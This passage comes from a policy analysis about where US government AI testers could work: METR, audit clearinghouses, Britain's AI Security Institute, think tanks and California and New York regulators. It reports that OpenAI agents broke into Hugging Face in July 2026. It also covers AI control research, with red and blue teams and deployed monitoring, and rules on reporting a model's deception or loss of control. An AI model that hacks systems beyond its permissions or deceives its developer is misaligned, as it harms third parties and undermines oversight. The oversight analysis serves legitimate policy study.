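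Independence is harder to judge. METR says it takes no money from the leading AI companies, so it depends on private donors, and it still needs the companies' consent to see anything that is not public. It investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the lead investigators is the spouse of Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have singled out people at METR for such ties and for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money and people into AI safety. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Others in the field told Curi that it has always been small and close-knit. That is true, but a White House that wants to ignore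 METR's findings could cite these ties as a reason.

Newer organizations are less far along. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote independent audits, though it does not carry them out itself. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes AVERI's plan for several levels of assurance, in which an auditor who sees more of a company's systems can vouch for more. Most outside auditors today are near the bottom of that scale because they test models through the same public interfaces that customers use. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, has set up a Frontier Security Institute to work with national security agencies. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, said in the announcement that those agencies need partners "fluent in both worlds". Former federal testers would fit that description well,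 but the institute is too new to have a track record.

Demand for such groups is about to grow, because the six companies have also promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December. According to Stan, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company will presumably choose and pay its own auditor, which would be awkward for a group like METR that refuses the companies' money.

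### A clearinghouse for AI auditors

Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a way around this problem in Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), published on 28 September. They point out that nobody relies on a carmaker's own word about crash safety or lets a drug company certify its own drugs. AI companies, they write, either evaluate their models themselves or pick the outsiders who do it. (This leaves out the American and British government institutes.)

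They propose a new federal body, the Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse, to oversee the firms that audit AI systems and accredit those that meet minimum standards. Companies that opted in would pay fees, which would help new auditors enter the market. The clearinghouse would also assign auditors to audits. Assignment does the most to protect independence, because an auditor the company could not choose would have less reason to please it.

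This arrangement could help a government recover its expertise because the testers would work for many separate firms. If a hostile administration neglected the clearinghouse for four years, the firms might still survive on other clients. A new administration would then find testers who were still practicing and a list of firms that had once met a federal standard.

The clearinghouse is the weak point. Garcia and Siegel Singh turn to private auditors partly because the Supreme Court has made federal agencies less independent. They cite *Loper Bright*, which ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission. But a federal clearinghouse would face the same pressure. A president who could not close the auditing firms might still influence who accredits them and which firm gets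 each audit. Because the fee is opt-in, companies could also stay out, so membership would have to offer some advantage, such as easier government contracts or cheaper insurance.

The idea has some political support. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a bipartisan draft bill in Congress as converging on outside verification, though Fathom campaigns for this and may overstate the support. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want to make audits mandatory, and that lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do.

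### Britain's AI Security Institute

A tester who wants to keep working for a government can look abroad, where Britain has the strongest institute. It has more than three times the American center's staff and six to eight times its budget, so it probably has about twice as much to spend per person, which leaves more for computing. OpenAI and Anthropic also give it more public credit for the vulnerabilities it finds.

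Irving describes work that the institute's money and government backing make possible. When companies agree that a threat is real and already have defenses against it, as with biological misuse, the institute's staff try to break those defenses. If companies have no defenses, the staff have to invent them as well. No developer was using AI control, meaning ways to stop a system from doing harm even if it tries to, when the institute began researching it, so the researchers split into one team that simulated the defenses and another that attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitoring of this kind.

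Officials also listened to him. Within days of arriving, he was helping to word the Seoul Commitments, safety promises that AI companies made at a summit in 2024. More recently, the British government and others made wide use of the institute's results on Anthropic's Mythos model. He says the bureaucratic obstacles shrank over time because teams that got results were given more freedom.

Irving's departure only partly supports the case for leaving. He is moving back to the San Francisco area for family reasons and will start a nonprofit to research alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend). He now values independent research much more than he used to. But he is not leaving in protest, will keep advising the institute, and writes that this is "an especially good time to be working in government". *Why I joined AISI* gave the need for coordination as one of his reasons for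 joining, and he says that reason still holds.

An American official who moved to the British institute would keep their skills, tacit knowledge and experience of turning test results into government advice. They might also stay in contact with former colleagues, since the two institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026. But the access agreements, records and legal authority would be British, and Washington could not simply take them over in 2029.

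People who move to London would still be exposed to politics. The British institute dropped the word "safety" from its name in February 2025, four months before the American one did. Meyer (2025) reported the change in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, along with a deal for Anthropic to help with public services. The British testers have clearly done well since then. But their work depends on support from ministers, and an election could change that, as one did in the United States.

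### Company consent and classified information

People who favor staying in government reply that outside groups cannot make a company show them anything, and cannot see the intelligence the government uses to judge which dangers are most urgent.

The federal center also relies on voluntary agreements, which weakens the first half of this objection. But the government gets better terms, because companies have let it test unreleased models, while most private auditors get only the public version. Companies have good reasons to keep a government happy, and an official who leaves loses that advantage.

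Law may narrow the gap in access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says that companies whose models could pose systemic risks should give external evaluators free access, Fortune (2026) reports. The code is a guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, so it gives testers no enforceable right to access. In the United States, outside access still depends mostly on companies' willingness to allow it. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' transparency was good but "only based on their goodwill".

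The second half of the objection is stronger, though outsiders can sometimes contribute without seeing the secrets. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test that the company Scale AI built under a joint research agreement with the center. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which got roughly half the questions right. The best scored about 67 percent. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous. Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train their models on them.

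The government chose chemistry as the subject. An official with access to threat reports can point outside testers toward a danger without explaining why, and the testers can then do most of the work in the open. The partnership was slow, publishing its first test 20 months after it began in February 2025, but it survived the threatened layoffs, the change of name and several changes of leadership at the center. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said the company could repeat the exercise in any field the government cared about, while leaving the analysis and policy decisions to officials. The government would still need some officials who knew enough to choose the right field and understand the results.

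## Think tanks as a source of staff for new administrations

A new president has more than 4,000 posts to fill, and over 1,300 of them need Senate approval. Campaigns have little time to find that many people, so both parties leave much of the search to think tanks. Someone who resigned from a federal AI post and hoped to return in 2029 would probably deal with this system.

While a party is out of power, think tanks close to it give former officials paid posts. Capital Research Center, a conservative watchdog, reports that one magazine called the Penn Biden Center, where several future Biden officials worked, a "holding pen". The former officials write policy manuals, sometimes including executive orders ready for signature, and collect the names of possible recruits. After the election, some of them join the transition team, which has about eleven weeks to study the agencies and propose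 appointees. The new president then appoints some of the people who wrote the plans to carry them out. 80,000 Hours notes that junior researchers sometimes follow a senior colleague into government.

### Heritage in 1981

The conservative Heritage Foundation was eight years old when Ronald Reagan took office. It had spent about $100,000 on *Mandate for Leadership*, a 20-volume plan for the whole executive branch with 250 contributors, which reached Reagan's desk at the end of his first week. Heritage also sent him résumés, including those of several of the plan's authors. *Power, Visibility Come To Heritage Foundation* (White, 1981) reports that 14 Heritage staff members served on transition teams and that a Heritage vice president worked temporarily in the White House personnel office. By September, the plan's editor and two authors of its education chapter had jobs at the Education Department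 (Education Week, 1981).

How much of the plan Reagan carried out is less clear. Heritage Foundation's *REAGAN AND HERITAGE* claims that the administration adopted or attempted nearly two-thirds of some 2,000 recommendations. The 2023 edition of the manual, Project 2025's *Mandate for Leadership*, claims that the administration implemented almost half by the end of its first year. Both figures come from Heritage, and the larger one includes attempts. But a draft of Heritage's own report on Reagan's first year concluded at the time that the administration "should and could have accomplished more", as White (1981) reported in *Reagan Given Passing Grade By Conservative Think tank*. The education authors had been asked how to abolish the Department of Education, which Reagan never did.

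### The Democratic think tanks in 2009 and 2021

John Podesta, who had been Bill Clinton's chief of staff, founded the Center for American Progress (CAP) in 2003, partly on Heritage's model. It grew from eight people to more than 180, according to *John Podesta*, a page on the Obama transition's website. Crowley's *The Shadow President* describes how CAP gave Democrats of different factions a salary and a public platform during the Bush years. CAP also produced a plan in 2005 for withdrawing from Iraq, which was close to Barack Obama's position by 2008, and a health care proposal that became a model for the main Democratic candidates' own proposals.

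Podesta then helped run Obama's transition. LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people, lists nine people with ties to both CAP and the transition, though that count includes people who joined CAP later. Some of those who entered government in 2009 later returned to CAP. *Think tank new ‘training ground’ for Obama’s green team* (Bravender, 2015) describes CAP as both a training ground for environmental officials and a place for them to work after leaving government.

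The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), founded in 2007, was smaller and focused on defense. One of its founders, Michèle Flournoy, co-led the Pentagon transition team and became the Pentagon's policy chief in February 2009. She held the post for three years (CNAS, 2012), then returned to the think tank. The other founder, Kurt Campbell, joined the State Department in June 2009 (CNAS, *Kurt Campbell Sworn in as Assistant Secretary of State*, 2009). A former board member became director of national intelligence, and *Next Round of DoD Leaders?* (2009) names two former advisers who got senior diplomatic posts.

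CNAS did much the same twelve years later, announcing in January 2021 that nine of its experts and alumni were joining the Biden administration, along with two board members, including Campbell (CNAS 2021). Its director of studies and three program directors left at the same time. CAP supplied more people, with nearly 70 of its employees in the administration by mid-2021, according to a Business Insider count cited by Fox News.

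Advocates of leaving government have careers like Campbell's in mind. He left, helped build an institution, returned to a senior post, left again and was called back. But he worked on foreign policy, where people can catch up after four years away mostly by reading and talking to others. Someone who tests AI models would have to catch up on models and methods that had changed several times in those years.

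### Project 2025 and the America First Policy Institute

Heritage repeated its 1981 effort on a much larger scale for the 2024 election. It led Project 2025, a coalition of conservative groups that Fortune (2023) described as a government-in-waiting. The project produced a new manual and, according to ProPublica, a database of more than 10,000 people vetted for loyalty to Trump's cause.

Trump disowned Project 2025 during the campaign but still hired from it. Axios' *Top Trump picks have ties to Project 2025* (2024) reported that he nominated at least 18 people who wrote or contributed to its manual. DeSmog's *MAPPED* (2025) counted more than 50 high-level officials, but it included anyone with links to the groups behind the plan. Bloomberg Law's *Over Half of Project 2025 Now in Place, Heritage Foundation Says* reported that, by Heritage's own count, the administration had acted on 283 of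 532 recommendations.

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) probably placed more people. Veterans of the first Trump administration founded it after Trump lost the 2020 election, and by 2023 it employed 172 people, including eight former cabinet secretaries, according to Cliffipedia's *America First Policy Institute*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. In August 2024 Trump chose one of AFPI's leaders, Linda McMahon, to help run his transition. *Inside the other think tank orbiting Trump world* (Waldman and Bravender, 2024) described this as a sign of the institute's growing influence.

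The Global Project Against Hate and Extremism's *Mapping the Authoritarian Movement* found 27 former AFPI officials in the new administration, compared with 17 contributors to the Project 2025 manual and eight people from Heritage. The group, which campaigns against the far right, says its figures are probably too low because it looked only at senior people. AFPI claimed in May 2025 that the administration had hired 73 of its alumni. At least six went to the Education Department, which McMahon now led. Kevin Hassett, who in 2026 compared the release of AI models to drug approval, had been an academic adviser to AFPI.

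This preparation seems to have sped up the start of the term. Brookings' *Assessing President Trump’s second-term staffing record* (2026) found that Trump announced 163 personnel choices during the transition, compared with 72 in 2016. He sent the Senate 66 nominations on his first day (the previous record since 1981 was Biden's 36) and 289 in the first quarter, but only 165 in the rest of the year. He also withdrew 54, nearly four times as many as Biden had in his first year, and Brookings blames careless vetting.

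These counts can make think tanks look more important than they are. Even AFPI's 73 alumni would fill less than 2 percent of the posts a president controls, though many of theirs were senior. Most of the people counted were also already well known to the president's circle. Of the 267 contributors to Project 2025, 144 had worked in the first Trump administration, according to Media Matters' *The Trump administration personnel with ties to Project 2025*. Many of them would probably have got jobs without Heritage. Nobody counts the former officials who spent four years at a think tank and were never asked back, so someone thinking of resigning cannot judge from the record how likely they are to return.

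### From Georgetown to the Biden White House

The best documented example in AI policy involves Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its founding director, Jason Matheny, joined the Biden White House in March 2021 and held several senior roles there until June 2022. While there, he hired Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, to help write the administration's AI policies. These details come from government records described in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

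Buchanan joined the White House on an IPA assignment. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed the university monthly. He took leave from his professorship, so he had a job to go back to. At the White House, he became one of the main architects of the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

The Examiner's main concern is who paid for CSET. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of the center's funding. Open Philanthropy's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, at about the time Matheny and Buchanan entered government. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the chip controls. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, wrote to federal agencies that AI fellows on such loans might be shaping policy to benefit their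 organizations' funders.

Buchanan replied that he had followed all the legal and ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had also used IPA assignments to hire AI experts. The Examiner concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them. The reimbursements also help Buchanan's case, since the government ended up covering his pay. Some concern remains, though, because someone on loan may expect to return to an institution that still depends on the same donor. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

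CAP has faced similar questions about its funding. *Time*, as quoted by Rampton in *Obama's Idea Factory*, put its annual funding at about $25 million, mostly from anonymous individuals, companies and unions. Donors' conflicts of interest would be more serious in AI testing than in general policy advice. If a donor owned shares in an AI company, a tester on loan from a group the donor supported might have to judge that company's model or a competitor's. The testing center could address much of this problem by publishing the lending group's funding sources and not assigning the tester to those models.

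### Whether a think tank has supplied a technical team

Almost everyone in this record became a political appointee or a policy adviser. The federal AI center's testers mostly hold merit-based career posts, so a president could not staff a testing team from a list like Project 2025's. A think tank could more easily supply the center's director, a few senior advisers and some people on IPA assignments. Susanna Blume, one of the CNAS program directors who left in 2021, went to help lead the Pentagon office that analyzes the cost of military programs. The office already had its analysts, so CNAS did not have to supply them.

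Tech Viaduct, a project of the Democratic-aligned Searchlight Institute, is the closest thing to a technical team waiting at a think tank. Government Executive's *These former government tech leaders are prepping day-one plans* (2026) reports that the team includes Marina Nitze, a former chief technology officer of the Department of Veterans Affairs; a senior engineer who was an adviser at the General Services Administration; and a procurement expert. Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, is a senior adviser. Denis McDonough, who was on leave from CAP when he worked on Obama's 2008 campaign and later became White House chief of staff, also advises the project.

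Even so, Tech Viaduct is writing draft orders and memos that it wants to give the next friendly president, for changing how the government buys technology, hires people and supervises programs. One member, Joshua Jacobs, said, "Even the best policies will accomplish nothing if you don't have effective operations." Jacobs ran the Veterans Benefits Administration when it had to carry out a large expansion of benefits for veterans exposed to toxic substances. The department got through the work with a hiring spree and mandatory overtime.

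Earlier in his career, Dickerson set up the Digital Service at Obama's request. He recruited hundreds of developers and designers directly for temporary tours in government, according to Creative Bureaucracy Festival's *Mikey Dickerson*. None of the cases described here, including this one, involves a ready-made team from a think tank.

The main weakness of think tanks as a refuge for AI testers is that testing skills fade there. A tester who spends three years writing memos will learn a lot about Washington but will get worse at reading transcripts and building tests. The memos may not achieve much either. 80,000 Hours quotes Andrew Selee, a former executive vice president of the Woodrow Wilson Center, as saying that most think tanks would probably fail most of the time if judged by whether governments adopted their policies.

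People can combine the two kinds of work, though. Dickerson and Nitze work for a firm that helps organizations through technical crises, which keeps them in practice. Two of CNAS's adjunct fellows joined the Biden administration, one as deputy director of the CIA. A former federal tester could work for a group that runs evaluations and advise a think tank on the side.

Think tanks can also preserve some institutional memory. Researchers at two universities have interviewed nearly 50 former federal digital services staff, and the Federation of American Scientists is using the interviews in its recommendations for rebuilding that capacity. The federation's *An open letter to the new NYC PIT Crew* describes conversations that it and Georgetown's Beeck Center had with more than 100 leaders of government digital teams about what made their work last. Interviews with former AI testers would cost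 little and could record which tests gave misleading results and why. They could not cover classified material or what companies had disclosed in confidence, and new staff would learn much less from reading them than from working with the testers.

### Preparations for 2029

Democrats have begun to copy Project 2025. The Bulwark's *A First Look at the Dems' Version of Project 2025* reports that they were impressed by how useful Trump had found a ready-made set of policies, orders and staff. Their best-known effort, Project 2029, has so far concentrated on policies. Its executive director, Chad Maisel, says in NOTUS's *Democrats Are Drafting 'Project 2029'* that it plans to publish dozens of proposals on subjects such as housing, health care and energy. The article mentions no database of recruits. Axios reports that CAP and the Roosevelt Institute have their own plans for influencing the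 next Democratic president.

AI has a small place in this work. Project 2029's first technology proposal was about protecting children online, including from harmful AI features. The project also intends to cover AI more generally, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rising stars in Democratic Party back new proposal for ‘Project 2029’*. House Democrats set up a commission on AI policy. But in January 2026, 11 advocacy groups complained that its leaders were too close to the technology industry, Axios reported.

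Tech Viaduct may do more for AI testing than either, though testing is not its subject. If it persuaded a new president to simplify federal hiring in the first week, the center could recruit testers sooner. *Preparing for 2029* (Travers, 2026) recommends coordinating the next administration's strategy centrally while leaving the substantive work decentralized. For AI testing, that would presumably mean someone with technical knowledge would have to write the center's part of the plan.

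Groups that specialize in AI policy mostly address the present government. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy offers a national security "playbook" for the White House after Mythos, listed in its *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. The Federation of American Scientists runs a fellowship that teaches people to develop AI safety policies, and its *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* indicates the demand. It makes sense to advise an administration that has started to take testing seriously, and some of the fellows may serve in the next one. But no group of either party appears to have published a plan for staffing the center in 2029 or a list of experienced testers willing to return.

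The next president may also be Republican. America First Policy Institute (AFPI)'s *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* argues that the government fell behind on AI because it lacked the "staff, mandate, and technical capacity" to see what was coming. Advocates of the Biden-era institute could make the same argument. AFPI's interim president, Greg Sindelar, also spoke of planning 100 years ahead in Axios' *America First Policy Institute's "100-year plan" for Trumpism* (2025). A former tester known only to Democratic think tanks would be badly placed if a Republican successor wanted to expand the center. 80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won't matter* similarly warns that a party affiliation can be required for some jobs and rule people out of others.

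### Competition for posts

Far more people want senior posts than can get them. Crowley reports that in late 2008 Democrats all over Washington were looking for a way to reach Podesta, and even his own staff could not find out whether they would get jobs. Richard Danzig, who chaired CNAS's board by the following summer, had been a leading candidate for defense secretary until Obama kept Bush's defense secretary. A think tank can also back the wrong candidate. Many people had regarded CAP as Hillary Clinton's future administration, but it kept its influence after she lost, partly because Podesta had made it officially neutral and let staff support Obama.

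Others object that the system keeps returning the same people to power. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, is involved in Project 2029, and a former Obama official told Fox News that this would lead only to "stupid, superficial changes". Supporters usually reply that a new administration needs people who already know how to run things.

Competition should matter less for testing jobs. METR could not fill its posts in 2026 even at very high salaries, so a qualified tester who wanted to return in 2029 would have few rivals. The director's job would draw more competition, since people with political connections and little technical experience would also want it.

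The shortage creates a different problem when a think tank's party wins and its staff leave for the government. The new administration "depleted" AFPI's ranks in 2025, according to E&E News' *Trump-aligned think tank announces new roster for 2nd term*. AFPI soon had new leaders, including two who had run cabinet departments in Trump's first term. CNAS likewise promoted its chief operating officer when Campbell left. Policy groups can usually replace the people they lose because Washington has plenty of former officials and ambitious analysts. A 35-person testing group would have much more trouble replacing ten people who left for the government.

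## Moving AI safety work to state governments

State governments can require an AI company to give them information and fine it if it refuses, which METR, the think tanks and the federal testing center cannot do. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws that use this power on the developers of the most capable models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The institute leans conservative, but its report calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

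States can also protect employees who report dangers, hire their own experts and set conditions on what they buy. In a March 2026 order on buying AI, the Governor of California (2026) asked officials how the state could avoid contracts with firms that courts find have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties.

The state jobs a federal AI tester could move to mostly do not involve testing yet, but California and New York are both considering changes that would create testing work.

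### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher AI safety bill in 2024 and convened experts to advise on a replacement. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* describes how their recommendations shaped SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025.

The law covers developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It doesn't cover models trained with less computing, however capable they are. Developers must publish basic information about each new frontier model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. New York later copied these categories, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier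 AI Developers* (2026).

Some information goes only to the state. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the portal for filing both. The California Legislature exempted these reports from the state's public records law and left enforcement to the attorney general, who can seek civil penalties.

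The summaries of internal use may be the most valuable part for a government that wants to understand new models. Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that companies often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Most of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were copies of an unreleased research model.

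Yet the incident rules did not cover that break-in, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). New York's definition, which closely follows California's, helps explain why. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A cyberattack by a model counts as a catastrophe only if it contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer can count without any injury, but only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. A company could therefore have a serious warning and no duty to report it as an incident. Such warnings would be much more useful to a future federal tester than reports of disasters that were already widely known.

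SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to Winshell (2025), *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The final law mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. That would probably include a former federal tester on a company's safety team, but not an engineer in another department who noticed a safety problem.

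Cal OES is a large agency that mainly handles disasters. The California Senate Budget Committee lists 1,914 positions for it in the governor's 2026–27 budget, across divisions that handle work ranging from emergency communications to earthquake safety. There appears to be no public figure for how many of these staff work on SB 53, or how many could judge an AI company's technical claims. At least one AI policy researcher, Michael Chen, has moved there from Oxford.

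California may also add more technical staff. In August 2026 Newsom ordered every state agency to appoint an AI cybersecurity officer and set up an AI cyber defense program in the Cybersecurity Integration Center, according to SC Media's *California launches AI cybersecurity initiative amid growing threats* (2026). The same center hosts the SB 53 portal, so people who defend the state's networks could work near those who read the companies' reports, though defending a network with AI is a different job from finding out what a new model can do.

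### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and approved amendments the following March that brought it closer to California's law. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires much the same documents as California's law but is stricter in several ways. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Fines start at $1 million and rise to $3 million for repeat violations. New York can also write further rules without new legislation, which California's law does not broadly allow.

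Reports go to the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which the state's Department of Financial Services supports. Large developers must register with DIGIT and pay a share of its running costs. These payments could make DIGIT less dependent on annual budget fights than the federal center. In November the attorney general added a unit to lead enforcement (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement*).

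DIGIT made its first full-time hire in September 2026, about three months before the law was to take effect. The new deputy director, Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The attorney general's unit is also led by a lawyer. Hiring lawyers makes sense for offices that will begin by registering companies and checking documents, but New York has not said how many technical staff it plans to hire.

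The Department of Financial Services has experience building specialist teams. Kaitlin Asrow, its acting superintendent, came from the Federal Reserve system in 2022 and ran the department's research and innovation division for four years. In *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*, Asrow (2026) told legislators that the team regulating virtual currency had tripled during that time. Her career also shows that people move from federal to state regulation in calmer times. AI testers may be harder to recruit, though.

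### Proposals that would require testers

In late October two New York legislators introduced a bill called RAISE Act 2.0. Fox-Sowell (2026) reports in *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* that it would require state-licensed examiners to evaluate developers' safety practices and risk assessments. DIGIT could also limit the computing power a company uses to train models or automate AI research, if necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for such laws, said examiners need the same technical background as company researchers so that companies cannot run "circles around them". He noted that outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face break-in had only a few days and limited access.

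California is moving in the same direction. In September Newsom signed an order to speed up AI oversight. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) contrasts the order with the veto two years earlier. Recent laws set up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems (SB 813) and a register of AI auditors (AB 1405). In November a state report went further, recommending mandatory independent testing throughout a model's development and the power to order an emergency shutdown. It also recommended letting the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Most of these recommendations would probably need new legislation.

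If either state adopts mandatory testing, it will need people to run tests or judge whether an auditor ran them well, and former federal testers could do both. Until then, a state job would use only some of their skills. They could use their experience to consider whether the test setup described in a company's summary was strong enough, but they would not build the test or read the transcripts.

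California also plans a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which could eventually reduce the cost of testing. According to State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, officials must give the legislature a framework for the cluster by 1 January 2027, but the cluster itself would still need to be built.

### Hiring former federal workers

Several states tried to recruit federal employees in early 2025. New York ran a campaign called "You're Hired", Hawaii promised quick job offers, and Pennsylvania told its agencies to count federal experience the same as state experience. Virginia, which then had a Republican governor, set up a jobs website for people who had lost federal posts. These campaigns aimed to fill vacancies of every kind, from nursing to engineering, and most federal AI testers kept their jobs, so the results would be weak evidence of whether states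 can recruit AI testers. No state is known to have hired a group of them.

California has used former federal officials mainly as advisers. Three of the four outside experts who advised on its November report had held federal posts, including Rob Reich, former senior adviser to the AI Safety Institute, and Alondra Nelson, former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Their advice may well shape the law, but part-time advisory work cannot maintain a testing team's skills.

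*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a November 2026 report on implementing SB 53, gives some idea of where people in this field go. Ziosi had 12 co-writers and several advisers. Since working on the report, Chen has joined Cal OES, a state agency, while Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has gone to Anthropic and Dean Ball, one of the advisers, to OpenAI. Two others moved to Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Five people are too few to establish a pattern.

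Pay is part of the reason, since state technical salaries seldom come close to METR's and often fall below what the federal center can pay. Developers fund DIGIT, so New York could charge them for higher salaries, but those salaries would still have to fit its civil service rules. The shortage also extends beyond AI safety. Fox-Sowell cites a November survey of state technology officials in which 75 percent called insufficient staffing a major challenge and 56 percent had no dedicated AI budget. Those officials mostly oversee how their own governments use AI, which is easier than checking the companies that build it.

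### What the public health alliances could reproduce

Public health is the closest parallel, because states tried to replace federal expertise within months of losing confidence in it. In June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed every member of the committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines. In September California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed the West Coast Health Alliance, and several northeastern states and New York City announced a similar collaboration. The western states issued joint vaccine recommendations two weeks after announcing their alliance. California also changed its law so that its vaccine rules no longer depended on the federal committee.

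In December 2025, Newsom recruited two former CDC leaders to advise California's new public health network, which would connect states, universities and technology companies. The administration had fired one of them, Susan Monarez, as CDC director that August, after less than a month in the post. The other, chief medical officer Debra Houry, had resigned the same week.

These arrangements reproduced advice quickly because medical societies already had their own vaccine committees, much of the evidence was public, and every state had a health department with doctors and epidemiologists. The alliances could not take over the CDC's national disease surveillance or its specialist laboratories. They also could not direct the federal program that buys vaccines for about half of American children, which still followed the federal committee's votes.

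AI testing is more like the laboratories than the advice. The most important evidence is inside companies, and no state has a department of model testers ready for new leaders to take over. An alliance of states could still share the information each one receives. Narayan proposes that New York send confidential AI safety reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. Smaller states would then not have to pay to build a secure system, but each would still need someone who could understand the reports.

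Like private testers, states lack access to classified information. A company might describe a biological risk to Cal OES in detail, but staff there could not check the description against what the intelligence agencies know. States also have no national mandate. California can demand reports from companies based there, and New York can demand them from companies that offer models to its residents, but neither can represent the country in talks with Britain's AI Security Institute.

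### Federal preemption

Congress can override state AI laws, a power called preemption, and the AI industry and the White House have pressed it to do so since 2025. The Senate rejected one attempt in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court.

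The executive order tells federal agencies to challenge state laws, as Spangler and DWT explain. Fox-Sowell describes it as "banning states from enforcing their laws", but an executive order cannot do that on its own. DWT's lawyers thought in April 2026 that SB 53 and the RAISE Act could be prime targets. New York has gone ahead anyway. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that DIGIT has opened registration for large developers, which have until 1 January to sign up.

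Congress has not passed a law that overrides these state rules. The main proposal, the Great American AI Act, would do so while giving the federal testing center more money, but in mid-November it was only a discussion draft. A separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, was still waiting for a committee to consider amendments in late August (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) says many have called the November election results a "blue tidal wave". The results probably make it harder to pass a law that overrides state rules and puts little in their place, although opposition to preemption has come from both parties.

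Supporters of preemption say companies should not have to follow dozens of conflicting laws. A White House official told Spangler that the "most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy" while the country is competing to lead in AI. Opponents reply that the federal government has no comparable law, so preemption now would replace state rules with almost nothing. Hochul called Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions". Ziosi et al. add in the SB 53 report that California's experience can give federal lawmakers evidence about what works.

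The complaint about conflicting laws is fairly weak against the current statutes. New York rewrote its law to resemble California's, and a company that can meet a 72-hour deadline can also meet a 15-day one. The complaint would be much stronger against RAISE Act 2.0. If DIGIT could limit the computing power used to train a model sold nationwide, a decision by one state's officials would affect the whole country.

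Someone considering a state job has reason to take preemption seriously, since a single act of Congress could remove the purpose of an office like DIGIT. Work on a state's own purchasing is safer, because even the December 2025 order called for a national law that would leave states free to decide how they buy and use AI.

### Returning people and records to Washington

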